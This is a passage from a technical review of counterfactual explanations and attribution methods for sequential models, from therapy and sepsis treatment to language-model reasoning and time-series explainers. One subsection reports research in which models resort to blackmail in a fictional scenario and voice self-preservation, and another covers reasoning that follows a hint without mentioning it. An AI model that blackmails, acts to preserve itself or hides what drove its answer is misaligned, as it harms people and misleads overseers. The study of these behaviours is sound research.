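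Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, applied the procedure to decisions that people take in steps. Each step has a state, an action and a reward, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. They looked for the sequence of actions, differing from the real one in at most k places, that would have earned the highest total reward. Trying changes one at a time would not work, because a different early action leads to different later states, in which other actions may be best.

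Their algorithm works backward from the end. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest expected reward from state s with r steps left and c changes still allowed. Then

h(s, r, c) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′, r − 1, c′) ]

where R is the reward, the sum runs over possible next states s′, and P is the transition probability given the noise inferred for that step. If a is the recorded action, c′ equals c, and otherwise it equals c − 1. When c is 0, only the recorded action is available. With n states, m actions and T steps, the amount of computation grows in proportion to n²mTk.

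They tried it on 73 patients who had each received 10 to 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The state was the severity of symptoms on a five-level scale, and the action was one of eleven session themes. Changing up to three themes brought modest gains for most patients, and more than 3 per cent for a fifth of them. For one patient, the expected gain was 9.5 per cent. The changes clustered at three sessions, starting when the depression began to worsen, and often replaced work on negative thoughts with "behavioural activation", which encourages patients to become active again. A psychologist from the original trial found this sensible, because work on negative thoughts is very hard when symptoms are severe.

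Vital signs vary continuously rather than in five levels. *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) extends the method to continuous states, using models in which each combination of state, action and next state corresponds to exactly one value of the noise. The tank with rain is such a model. Abduction then recovers a single noise value for each step, so the counterfactual is deterministic. But the search becomes harder because nearly every sequence of actions leads to states that no other sequence reaches, so the backward calculation has no table of states to fill in. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size.

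The search for counterfactual sequences uses A*, which explores the most promising ones first. A* needs an upper limit on the reward still available from any state. This limit comes from assuming that similar states have similar futures. With twelve steps and three changes, there are more than 3 million sequences, but the search took about as much work as checking 7,400 of them.

The data came from 15,992 intensive-care patients with sepsis, in four-hour steps. The actions were 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, and the outcome was an organ-failure score summed over time. With three actions changed, the median improvement was 5 per cent. For 176 patients it was at least 15 per cent, and Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez suggest that doctors review such cases.

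In both studies, the same model proposed the alternative treatment and estimated its benefit, and no patient received that treatment. The studies also assume that the recorded state includes everything that affected both the choice of treatment and its result. This assumption would fail if doctors gave more fluid to patients who looked sicker than their charts indicated, and the model could wrongly learn that fluid does harm.

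### Why data may not settle the answer

Suppose treatments A and B each lead to recovery with probability 0.5, and a patient who received A recovered. Whether the same patient would have recovered under B depends on the hidden mechanism, and very different mechanisms could produce these probabilities.

| Mechanism | Recover under both | Only under A | Only under B | Under neither | Chance that this patient recovers under B |
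|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same patients respond to both | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 1 |
| The responses are unrelated | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.5 |
| Opposite patients respond | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 |

A trial with a million patients would find 50 per cent recovery in each group under all three mechanisms. It could not distinguish between them because each patient receives only one treatment, so its results are consistent with any answer from 0 to 1.

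The range is not always this wide. Let p be the probability of what happened under the action taken, and q the probability of the outcome of interest under the alternative. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, derive closed formulas for the range, which without further assumptions runs from

max(0, (p + q − 1)/p) to min(1, q/p)

If B leads to recovery with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, the patient's chance of recovery under B lies between 0.8 and 1. Data narrow the range of possible answers for a single case more when the process is more predictable.

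With more than two outcomes, two models that fit the data equally well can give contradictory answers to counterfactual questions, each with complete certainty. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example with four possible next states.

| Next state | Probability under the recorded action | Probability under the alternative |
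|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 30% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% |

A transition can be modeled by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, with each state occupying a stretch of that line as long as its probability. The process went to state 2, so if the states are laid out in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, a number in that range leads to state 3, but if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it leads to state 4. The order doesn't affect any of the probabilities, so no data can reveal it.

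Oberst and Sontag find the answer of state 3 unintuitive, since the alternative action makes state 3 less likely and leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged. They rule it out with a condition called *counterfactual stability*. Under this condition, the outcome can change from the recorded one to another only if the alternative action makes that other outcome more likely relative to the recorded one. The *Gumbel-max* model satisfies this condition. It gives each next state a score, the logarithm of its probability plus a random number from the Gumbel distribution, and the state with the highest score occurs. This reproduces the original probabilities exactly. For a counterfactual, the analyst draws random numbers that give the recorded state the highest score, replaces the probabilities with those of the alternative action, and checks which state then has the highest score. The method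 of Tsirtsis and colleagues uses this model for its transition probabilities.

In the treatment example, A and B have identical probabilities, so Gumbel-max selects the same outcome under both, and the patient is certain to recover under B. Stability alone implies this, because with two outcomes it always gives the recorded outcome the highest probability in its range. If B's recovery rate were 0.4, the range would be 0 to 0.8 and Gumbel-max would give 0.8. The upper end is reasonable when both treatments help the more robust patients. But if A works only for people with one genetic variant and B only for people with the other, the true probability is 0.

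Tsirtsis and colleagues read the modest gains in the therapy study as a sign that most therapists chose nearly optimal themes, but the stability assumption may also have contributed to them. It makes the recorded next state more likely in the counterfactual, so a week in which a patient got worse tends to stay bad under a different theme.

The sepsis model avoids the random scores but assumes that each vital sign equals a predicted value plus a scaled noise term. If the scale is positive, a patient who responded better than 90 per cent of similar patients to one dose would also do so under any other dose. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that, within a class of models that includes theirs, all models with the same transition probabilities give the same counterfactuals. The theorem cannot establish that a model in this class describes real patients.

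Lally and colleagues compute the lowest and highest counterfactual probability of every transition across all compatible causal models, then choose the actions with the best worst-case reward. Their main version keeps the stability condition and adds monotonicity, which prevents a state that could have occurred but didn't from becoming more likely in the counterfactual than it ordinarily is. Gumbel-max can violate monotonicity, and in one of their examples it raises the probability of such a state from 0.60 to 0.65. Users can drop either condition.

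The average width of the ranges in their tests depended mostly on how random the environment was.

| Environment | No assumptions | Stability | Stability and monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, fairly predictable | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.082 |
| Grid world, very random | 0.646 | 0.638 | 0.552 |
| Simulated sepsis treatment | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.138 |

Lally and colleagues conclude that their assumptions aren't overly restrictive, but the averages don't show how much the effect of these assumptions varies. They have no effect if the recorded and alternative actions have no possible next state in common, whereas in the treatment example, stability shrinks the range from its full width to a single point.

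When they evaluated each plan under the least favourable compatible model, theirs scored higher than the Gumbel-max plan in every environment (1,660 against −85 in the sepsis simulation, for example), partly because their method optimises the worst case. For one disastrous sepsis trajectory, the Gumbel-max plan did better on average, although neither plan reliably improved on what had happened. Their formulas were also 4 to 251 times faster, because Gumbel-max estimates its probabilities by sampling.

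### Counterfactuals under chaos

Even when the equations are known, chaos can make a counterfactual unreliable. Aalaila and colleagues tested this on two chaotic systems, Lorenz and Rössler, and on logistic growth, in which a population rises and then levels off. They simulated each system with random disturbances, added measurement noise, and then used a particle filter to estimate the states, parameters and disturbances. A particle filter tracks many candidate values and gives more weight to those that fit the measurements.

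To create the counterfactuals, they shifted the first coordinate of the chaotic systems' starting point by 0.0001 and raised the logistic model's starting population from 10 to 20. They ran each model forward with the inferred disturbances and compared the result with a reference trajectory from the same altered start. For the Lorenz system, the two trajectories visibly separated after about 500 steps with the true parameters, 300 with the estimated ones, and only 10 with parameters drawn from the filter's range of plausible values. The logistic counterfactuals stayed close to the reference, which is easier because different starting populations end up at the same level.

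The reconstruction of the recorded Lorenz trajectory remained accurate throughout, probably because each new measurement corrects it. A counterfactual trajectory has no measurements to correct it, so a model's fit to the record is weak evidence that its counterfactuals are accurate. After about 13 time units, even the true Lorenz counterfactual would have little in common with the record.

Aalaila and colleagues computed the reference trajectory without any disturbances, which makes it a flawed benchmark. The three-step procedure keeps the disturbances that occurred, so even a perfect counterfactual would have drifted away from this reference. A better test would have rerun the simulation from the shifted start with the original disturbances. The comparison between the three parameter settings is more informative because all three share the flaw, but the early separation with sampled parameters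 partly reflects uncertainty about the parameters.

### Rerunning a language model's reasoning

An analyst can return a language model to an earlier point in its trajectory, which is impossible with a patient. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities that depend on all the text so far, so the text is in effect the state. The analyst can cut the text off anywhere, change a sentence and let the model continue as often as needed.

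In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this with a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25 to 75 per cent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote a replacement. They excluded replacements that were too similar in meaning to the original, and measured how much the distribution of final answers differed between the two sets.

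Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, such as by going back on an earlier step, had the largest effects. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces an immediate answer, ranked calculations highest instead. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed, in sentence 13, converting the number to decimal first, which led to the correct answer, 19. The reruns showed a sharp rise in accuracy at sentence 13, but the forced answers did not, because the calculation was still to come and sentence 13 affected the answer almost entirely through the sentences after it.

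Bogdan and colleagues also tried to isolate direct effects by blocking the model's access to one sentence and measuring the change in its predictions for each later one. These scores correlated weakly with the results of the reruns, at 0.20 on average, and somewhat more strongly for sentences close together. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) repeated the blocking analysis on two larger models and found that blocking predicted the logical links between steps no better than choosing the most recent steps. The reruns use no blocking, so this result doesn't affect them.

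#### Edits that the model would not have made

The difference between editing and rerunning also matters for text. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether certain sentences, such as expressions of doubt, would deter models from blackmail in a fictional scenario where they sometimes resort to it. Inserting sentences that the researchers wrote or copied from other reasoning changed the blackmail rate very little. Sentences with the intended meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. The inserted sentences often fitted badly with the surrounding text, and the model ignored or soon overrode them. An analyst who used only handwritten edits would have concluded that the written reasoning hardly matters.

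Deleting a sentence may not remove its content either, because the model can express the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea no longer appeared. Statements of self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision, whereas plans were harder to remove and affected it more. However, the comparison keeps only continuations in which the idea never returns. If the model turns away from blackmail early in a continuation, it is less likely to mention a blackmail plan, so the missing plan may partly be a result of the decision rather than its cause.

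They also measured a purely mediated effect. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer and selected 40 pieces of reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint, kept the first few sentences and let the model continue. The more sentences they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a jump at any one sentence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) similarly found that when a prompt contained a cue, most responses had no step that lastingly changed the expected result by at least 0.1. A list of the most important sentences would miss an influence spread across many sentences in this way.

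#### What a rerun compares

Estimates from reruns have sampling error. *Forking Fast* (2026) confirmed that this error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so a success rate near 50 per cent from 100 reruns has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

Success can also rise along the text simply because each continuation has a limited length, and a later starting point leaves less work to fit into it. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) compared continuations with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens, using two small models and 89 mathematics problems. Only one of the 178 combinations of model and problem passed the test for a partial solution whose value a fresh start could not match. Bogdan and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing two sentences at the same position.

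A rerun also draws new random numbers, so it shows what usually follows a changed sentence, not what would have followed on that occasion. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) recovers random numbers consistent with the original text and reuses them after the change. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a two-token example of the same approach. If the model chose token A over token B when A's probability was 0.6, and the change raises that probability to 0.7, the model still chooses A in the counterfactual text.

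A language model's random sampler is software, so the analyst can look it up or choose it, but the choice still affects the counterfactual. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the Gumbel method always makes the original token more likely than it would be in a fresh rerun, which keeps the counterfactual text close to the original. A sampler that lays the tokens out along a line, like the states in Oberst and Sontag's example, could produce a different counterfactual from the same model and probabilities.

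## Attribution methods designed for sequences

A patient-monitoring model takes a time series as input but does not generate one, so an analyst cannot restart it halfway through and let it continue, as they could with a language model. Instead, analysts usually remove part of the recorded series and observe how the output changes. The designer of such a method has to decide what counts as one input, what replaces a removed input, and which of the model's predictions to explain. Two methods can differ on all three choices and still produce similar-looking heat maps.

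### What counts as one input

A hospital model that takes 20 measurements an hour for 48 hours has 960 inputs if every reading is treated separately. The Shapley formula then runs over 2⁹⁶⁰ sets of inputs, and any sample can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Neighbouring readings also carry much the same information, so the formula divides the credit into hundreds of tiny shares. Grouping readings into coarser units reduces both problems.

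| Unit | Inputs | Sets of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Each reading | 960 | about 10²⁸⁹ |
| Each variable in 12-hour windows | 80 | about 10²⁴ |
| Each hour, all variables together | 48 | about 280 trillion |
| Each variable, all hours together | 20 | about a million |
| The latest 13 hours singly, the earlier 35 as one group | 14 | 16,384 |

The grouping in the last row comes from *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020), which explains a recurrent network that scores bank transactions for signs of a stolen account. The network's internal state carries information forward from earlier logins, transfers and changes of settings. To credit these earlier events as well as the latest one, TimeSHAP replaces values throughout the sequence with their averages in the training data. It can replace whole events, whole features or groups of cells. Replacing only the latest event and leaving the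 internal state unchanged would measure only that event's direct effect.

The algorithm prunes the distant past by splitting the sequence into an older and a newer part and computing the exact Shapley value of each, which requires evaluating only four sets. It starts with only the latest event in the newer part and moves the split back one event at a time until the older part's value falls below a tolerance. It then treats the older part as one input. In 1,000 sequences that the model had flagged, a tolerance of 0.025 cut the median number of inputs from about 139 to 14. With a budget of 32,000 sampled sets, the share of sequences short enough for an exact calculation rose from 10 to 58 per cent. The values still varied a lot between repeated runs, with a standard deviation about as large as their mean, though values near zero inflate that ratio.

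To explain single cells, each of which is one feature at one event, TimeSHAP first finds the events and features with large attribution values. It then evaluates separately only the cells where those events and features intersect, and groups the rest. With 60 events and 10 features, two important events and three important features leave 13 groups to evaluate instead of 600 cells.

In one account with 286 events, the largest attribution went to a settings change four events back, and the transaction under review got almost none. A method that replaced only the latest event would have missed this. But pruning assumes that older events are unimportant if their total effect is small. If an old password change raised the fraud score by 0.3 and an old identity check lowered it by 0.3, their effects would cancel, and pruning would hide both in a group with a value near zero.

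In *WindowSHAP* (2023), Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues objected that the decisive moment can lie anywhere in a series, so they grouped neighbouring steps throughout the series. Their framework has three versions.

- The stationary version cuts each variable's series into windows of equal length and computes one Shapley value per window.
- The sliding version moves a single window along the series and at each position compares the readings inside it with those outside. A time step's score is an average over the windows that cover it.
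- The dynamic version starts with the whole series as one window and halves any window whose value exceeds a threshold, until none does or the number of windows reaches a limit.

Ordinary KernelSHAP took 104 seconds and about 90 gigabytes of memory on a brain-injury model with 62 variables over 120 hours. Grouping the hours into ten-hour windows cut the processor time by 80 per cent.

All three versions divide a window's credit equally among its steps. In a 12-hour window, one alarming hourly reading therefore gets the same credit as each of the eleven ordinary ones. Nayebi and colleagues consider it an advantage that opposite values in neighbouring steps cancel within a window. This removes noise, but it would also remove a real pattern, such as a spike whose rise increases the predicted risk and whose fall reduces it. They acknowledge that the dynamic version's threshold is hard to set,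 because the values add up to the prediction and so tend to be smaller when the prediction is small.

Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2025), in *TSHAP*, simplified the sliding version for series with one variable. For a window w in a series x, with a background series x̄ to fill whatever is missing, the value is

φ(w) = ½ [ f(x) − f(x without w) + f(w alone) − f(x̄) ]

This takes four model runs and no sampling. Le Nguyen and Ifrim call it exact, which is true for a game with two players, the window and everything else. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if three widely separated spikes are all present, and 0 otherwise. Removing any spike drops the output to 0, and no spike alone raises it, so each gets a half and the total is 1.5. Ordinary Shapley values would give each a third. Overlapping windows also spread credit across neighbouring steps. With ten-step windows, a single decisive step keeps a tenth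 of its credit, and the rest goes to the nine steps on either side. A second version of TSHAP reduces this spread by merging neighbouring windows with large values into one region and recomputing the region's value.

How best to divide a series into segments remains an open question. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compares eight methods, including division into equal-length segments.

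### What replaces a removed input

Many methods replace removed readings with zeros, on the assumption that zero carries no information. Le Nguyen and Ifrim tested this by training classifiers on 49 two-class datasets and giving each one a series of zeros. In 42 cases the classifier gave one class a probability above 95 per cent. They recommend choosing replacement values (the background) for which the predicted probability is close to one half, so that the attribution explains why the model favours one class over the other. For a numerical prediction, the user has to choose the reference value.

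Averages are not neutral either. TimeSHAP's average event is a mixture of logins, transfers and changes of settings, which no customer could produce.

Dynamask, which Jonathan Crabbé and Mihaela van der Schaar introduced in 2021, blurs readings instead of deleting them. It gives each reading a number between 0 and 1. A reading with a 1 keeps its value, while a lower number replaces the value with an average over nearby times, and the lower the number, the wider the average. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers jointly to keep the model's output close to the original while leaving only a limited share of the readings unblurred. The numbers form a mask and are not shares of the output. Each new series needs its own optimisation, with a forward and a backward pass at every adjustment, so the model has to be differentiable.

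Blurring in time removes only what changes over time. If a patient's temperature stays at 39 °C for 48 hours, blurring leaves the readings unchanged. If the model predicts an infection because of the fever, Dynamask can therefore mask every temperature reading without changing the prediction.

Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, had already tried filling the gaps with realistic values. Their method, FIT (Feature Importance in Time), applies to models that update a predicted probability at every step. It needs a *generator*, a second network that learns from the same data to draw plausible next readings given the past. Let X(t) stand for all readings up to time t, and S for the new readings whose importance is in question. Then

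I(S, t) = KL( p(y | X(t)) ‖ p(y | X(t−1)) ) − KL( p(y | X(t)) ‖ p(y | X(t−1), S) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The first term is the shift in the prediction caused by all the new readings. The second is the part of that shift that S leaves unexplained. To compute it, FIT keeps S fixed, draws the other new readings from the generator conditional on S, and averages the model's predictions over many draws.

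Suppose a patient's predicted risk of death rises from 20 to 60 per cent in an hour, which makes the first term 0.38. If the new blood pressure alone would have moved the prediction to 50 per cent, 0.02 remains unexplained, so blood pressure scores 0.36. If the new heart rate alone would have left the risk at 20 per cent, heart rate scores zero. If the new temperature alone would have lowered the risk to 10 per cent, temperature scores −0.37.

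With ten draws per reading, the 48 hours and 20 variables require 9,600 sampled predictions, plus training the generator. Shapley values would need far more, but FIT's scores do not sum to a meaningful total. Two readings that carry the same information each get full credit. If the risk rises only when two readings are both abnormal, each may get no credit when scored alone, so Tonekaboni and colleagues allow S to contain several variables. A reading that keeps a high risk high also gets no credit, because the prediction has not changed.

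### Which prediction is being explained

FIT credits a reading only for the change in the prediction at the moment the reading arrives. If a network stores an abnormal value and raises its predicted risk three hours later because of it, FIT gives the value no credit for the rise. Tonekaboni and colleagues left such delays to later work.

Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, addressed them with WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time). Let i(a…b) be the change in the prediction at step b when a generator replaces one variable's readings from step a to step b. The importance of the reading at a for the prediction at b is

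I(a, b) = i(a…b) − i(a+1…b)

When a and b are the same step, only the first term remains. Suppose an abnormal reading at hour 5 triggers an alarm at hour 8. Replacing the readings from hours 5 to 8 prevents the alarm, but replacing only those from hours 6 to 8 does not, so WinIT attributes the alarm to hour 5. Replacing hour 5 alone might have had no effect, because later readings of the same variable often reveal what the replaced reading was. WinIT then averages I(a, b) over the predictions in a window after a. With a ten-step window, this takes up to ten times as many predictions as FIT.

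For a given prediction, these differences add up to the effect of replacing the variable over the whole window. WinIT therefore treats time much as asymmetric Shapley values do, and assigns most of the credit for a fever to its first hour. Effects that take longer than the window to appear receive no credit, and averaging reduces an effect on only one of ten predictions to a tenth of its size.

WinIT's replacements are also less realistic than FIT's. Its generator predicts the missing values from the past alone, without using the other variables' current readings, which stay unchanged. For example, it can pair a normal blood pressure with a heart rate recorded during a collapse.

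*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) introduces IT-SHAP, a more direct method that applies TimeSHAP to every intermediate prediction, using only the steps up to that point. For 48 hourly predictions, this produces 48 separate explanations with up to 1,176 hourly scores in total, which someone still has to summarise.

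Forecasting models output a series, so an input's importance can vary across forecast steps. *TempShap*, from October 2026, keeps every cell as a separate input and computes a Shapley value for each combination of input cell and forecast step. Unlike a single score per variable, these values can show both when in the input window a variable matters (by averaging their absolute values over the forecast steps) and how much it matters at each forecast step (by averaging their absolute values over the input window).

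The algorithm starts by setting every input cell to its training average. It then restores the true values one at a time in random order and records how each one changes the result. With 960 cells, an ordering takes 961 model runs, each of which returns all the forecast steps. The paper's profiles use 32 random orderings and their reverses, which would take 61,504 runs for one series of this size. Across an ordering and its reverse, each cell in any pair comes before the other once, so their joint effect is split evenly. For a linear forecaster, a single ordering and its reverse therefore give the exact values.

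TempShap divides up the change in squared error rather than the forecast. Suppose the forecast is 0 without a cell and 2 with it. The cell's credit then depends on the true value, even though the forecaster uses the cell the same way each time. If the true value is 2, the cell gets a credit of 4 for removing the error. If it is 1, the credit is zero, because forecasts of 0 and 2 are equally wrong, and if it is −1, the credit is −8. The paper states that the method explains errors after the fact, not live predictions, and it also tries a version based on the forecast. On its three real datasets, most of the "when" profiles were nearly flat, so the average lag it reports for each variable reveals little.

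### Explainers trained in advance

Dynamask and the Shapley methods compute an explanation from scratch for every series. A learned explainer is a network that is trained once on many series and then produces a mask for a new one in a single pass. TimeX (2023) trains a second network to imitate the classifier on masked series, so that series the classifier represents as similar also have similar representations in the second network.

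Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, object that masked series are often off-manifold, which makes a classifier's response to them unreliable. Their successor to TimeX, called TimeX++, uses the *information bottleneck* principle. The aim is to find a part X′ of the series X that contains as little information about X as possible while still determining the prediction Y. Formally, X′ minimises

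I(X; X′) − α I(X′; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and α sets the trade-off. Nobody can compute these terms for long series, so TimeX++ trains two networks on an approximation.

1. An extractor gives each cell a probability π of staying in the series, and draws a mask from these probabilities.
2. A generator turns the masked series into one that resembles real data.
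3. The classifier labels the generated series. The training objective favours agreement with the original prediction, and penalises masks that carry too much information or switch on and off from one step to the next.

The information penalty for each cell is

π ln(π/r) + (1 − π) ln((1 − π)/(1 − r))

Zheng and colleagues describe the penalty as enforcing sparse masks, but whether it does depends on r. At their default for attribution, r = 0.5, the penalty is 0.69 for a cell that is certain to be kept or certain to be dropped, and zero for a cell with an even chance of either. It therefore pulls cells that the classifier does not need towards a score of 0.5, not towards zero. The scores can still rank the cells, but they do not identify the smallest part of the series that would be enough for the prediction. At r = 0.1, which Zheng and colleagues use when searching for counterfactuals, the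 penalty is 2.30 for keeping a cell and 0.11 for dropping it, so it does favour small masks.

The generator is also a possible weak point. It receives the complete original series along with the mask, so it could restore evidence that the mask removed. The classifier's output would then appear to support a mask that misses this evidence. Another penalty keeps the generated series close to a version with background values in the removed cells, which makes such leaks less likely but does not rule them out.

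### From highlighted points to named patterns

Someone who sees a highlighted stretch of a series still has to work out what is special about it. *ShapeX* (2025) learns *shapelets*, short subsequences that help to tell the classes apart, and computes Shapley values for the segments of a series that match them. The scores therefore apply to patterns instead of arbitrary windows, but the patterns are not named.

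*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses experts' existing names for the parts of a signal. Cardiologists, for example, divide a heartbeat on an electrocardiogram into the P-wave, the sharp QRS complex and the T-wave. GRAIL describes each region by a few readable features, such as the height of the main spike and the width of the QRS complex, and uses these as inputs. The patient's age and sex are also inputs, on the same scale.

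When a feature is absent, GRAIL draws a value for it from a reference group, by default normal cases. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves, then redraws the region to match its features and join the signal on either side. The method computes Owen values, a form of Shapley value in which the features of one region stay together in every ordering, so that their values add up to the region's. It uses the same random draws before and after restoring a feature so that chance differences between draws don't affect the comparison. Each region also has one extra input for the part of the signal its features don't capture, because a few features never reproduce a heartbeat perfectly.

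One test used a model that detects left-ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle that doctors recognise chiefly from the QRS complex. In 25 of 40 cases, the most important input was the patient's age, which an explanation confined to the ECG signal could not have shown.

The calculation takes about 18 seconds per heartbeat. For routine use, Menadjiev and colleagues train a second network that approximates the values about a thousand times faster. If nobody has marked the regions, an algorithm has to find them, which Menadjiev and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem.

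They also write that redrawing keeps every combination of inputs realistic, but the method can't ensure this. By default it computes interventional values, so it can combine a normal QRS complex with a diseased patient's T-wave, or a young person's age with an old person's heartbeat. The joins are smooth, but a real heart may never produce such a combination. The generator's uncertainty was also poorly calibrated. In their tests, the largest gaps between the predicted and actual shares of held-out readings below a given level were between 23 and 40 percentage points.

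Familiar names can also mislead readers. A high value for the QRS complex shows that the model relies on that region, but not that it uses the region as a cardiologist would. Menadjiev and colleagues plan to study whether domain experts find the explanations useful.

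## Tests with planted answers and tests by deletion

Two heat maps of the same series can highlight different hours, and looking at them does not show which one describes the model correctly. Researchers mostly test attribution methods either by generating synthetic data in which they choose the decisive inputs, or by deleting the inputs that a method ranks highest and measuring how much the prediction changes. In both cases, the resulting ranking of methods depends heavily on how the researchers set up the test.

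### An early benchmark

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, built 70 synthetic datasets. Each series had 50 variables and 50 time steps of background noise from one of seven processes. They typically added 1 to every value in a chosen block of variables and time steps for one class, and subtracted 1 for the other. The block could stay in the middle, move between samples, or cover only a few variables or a few time steps.

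They trained an LSTM, an LSTM with attention to earlier inputs, a Transformer, and a temporal convolutional network, which slides learned filters along the series. They reported results for models that were more than 95 per cent accurate, and compared the scores from ten attribution methods with random scores.

The methods usually found the right time steps but not the right variables. When a few variables mattered at a time step, the map tended to highlight almost all 50. The type of network affected the scores more than the attribution method did, and in many cases the maps were little better than random. The same methods gave clear maps when an image classifier treated the series as a picture, or when the convolutional network received the data as one long series. Ismail and colleagues concluded that the problem comes from combining time and variables in one input, but they left the mechanism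 as an open question.

As a remedy, they proposed temporal saliency rescaling, which can be added to any attribution method.

1. Set all variables at one time step to zero, recompute the map and add up how much its scores change. Repeat for every time step.
2. At each time step whose total exceeds a threshold, do the same for one variable at a time.
3. Multiply the two totals to get the score of each variable at each time step.

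For gradient maps of the convolutional network, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 when the block was in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved. Precision is the share of highlighted inputs that belong to the planted answer, and recall is the share of the planted answer that the map highlights. The maps were still poor, with average precision below 0.4 in both cases. The remedy also takes much more computation. If ten of the 50 time steps pass the threshold, it needs 551 maps instead of one.

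### The hidden-state benchmark

In Ismail and colleagues' data, each series has one label. Tonekaboni and colleagues created a benchmark for explanations of models that update their prediction at every step. In this benchmark, now usually called "State", the variable that determines the label changes over time. A hidden process switches between two states and generates three variables. The label depends on only one of these variables at a time, and a different one in each state. The model receives the variables but not the state.

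Their answer key counted an input as important only if it was the decisive variable when the state changed. Gradient methods typically found the right variable but highlighted it for as long as the state lasted, which counted as a mistake under this key. Their own method, FIT, suited the key well because it assigns importance to a reading only when the prediction shifts. FIT's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.171, against 0.038 for DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input, and 0.027 for LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one case.

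Crabbé and van der Schaar, who developed Dynamask, later changed the key to count the decisive variable at every time step. With this key, the order of the methods reversed. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) reports an average precision of 0.944 for LIME, 0.926 for DeepLIFT and 0.483 for FIT, although FIT had the best recall. The 2020 and 2025 scores use different formulas, so only the order is comparable. Neither key is wrong, because the first marks what changed the prediction and the second marks what the current label depends on.

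In the newer version, as Jang and colleagues describe it, the process moves to the second state with 90 per cent probability, whichever state it is in now. After the first step, the past therefore contains no information about the present, and a model could do as well as possible by looking only at the current readings. A method could score highly on this benchmark without handling any dependence over time.

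A related benchmark, Switch-Feature, does have such dependence. It has three states, each with its own decisive variable, and a state lasts about 20 steps on average. The table shows recent results from this benchmark and two others with planted answers, SeqComb-MV (four variables) and LowVar (two variables), both with 200 steps. Extrmask and ContraLSP learn a mask, as Dynamask does.

| Comparison run by | Data and score | Their own method | Best other method | Integrated gradients | Dynamask |
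|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues, 2025 | Switch-Feature, average precision | TIMING, 0.93 | Extrmask, 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Jang and colleagues, 2025 | Switch-Feature, average recall | TIMING, 0.43 | ContraLSP, 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | SeqComb-MV, area under precision-recall curve | TimeX++, 0.76 | TimeX, 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | LowVar, area under precision-recall curve | TimeX++, 0.95 | Integrated gradients, 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.14 |

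The developers of a competing method ran every comparison in the table. Integrated gradients, which was not designed for time series, comes second on LowVar but does badly on SeqComb-MV, so a method's performance on one dataset is a poor guide to its performance on another.

### When the model has learned a different rule

A planted answer describes how the designer generated the data, but an explanation should describe the model. As Jang and colleagues point out, the model may not rely on the inputs that the designer made decisive.

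In the State data, the best possible model has to rely on more than the variable that determines the label, because it must infer the hidden state from the readings. The label depends on the second variable in state A, which is rare, and on the third in state B. The second variable averages 1.6 in state A and −0.4 in state B. If all three readings lie midway between their averages for the two states, the formulas that generate the data give a 40 per cent chance of a positive label. Raising the second variable by 1 increases this to 64 per cent, almost entirely because the higher reading makes state A more likely. If the process is actually in state B, the answer key gives the second variable no importance at that moment, so an attribution method that correctly reports the model's reliance on it scores lower.

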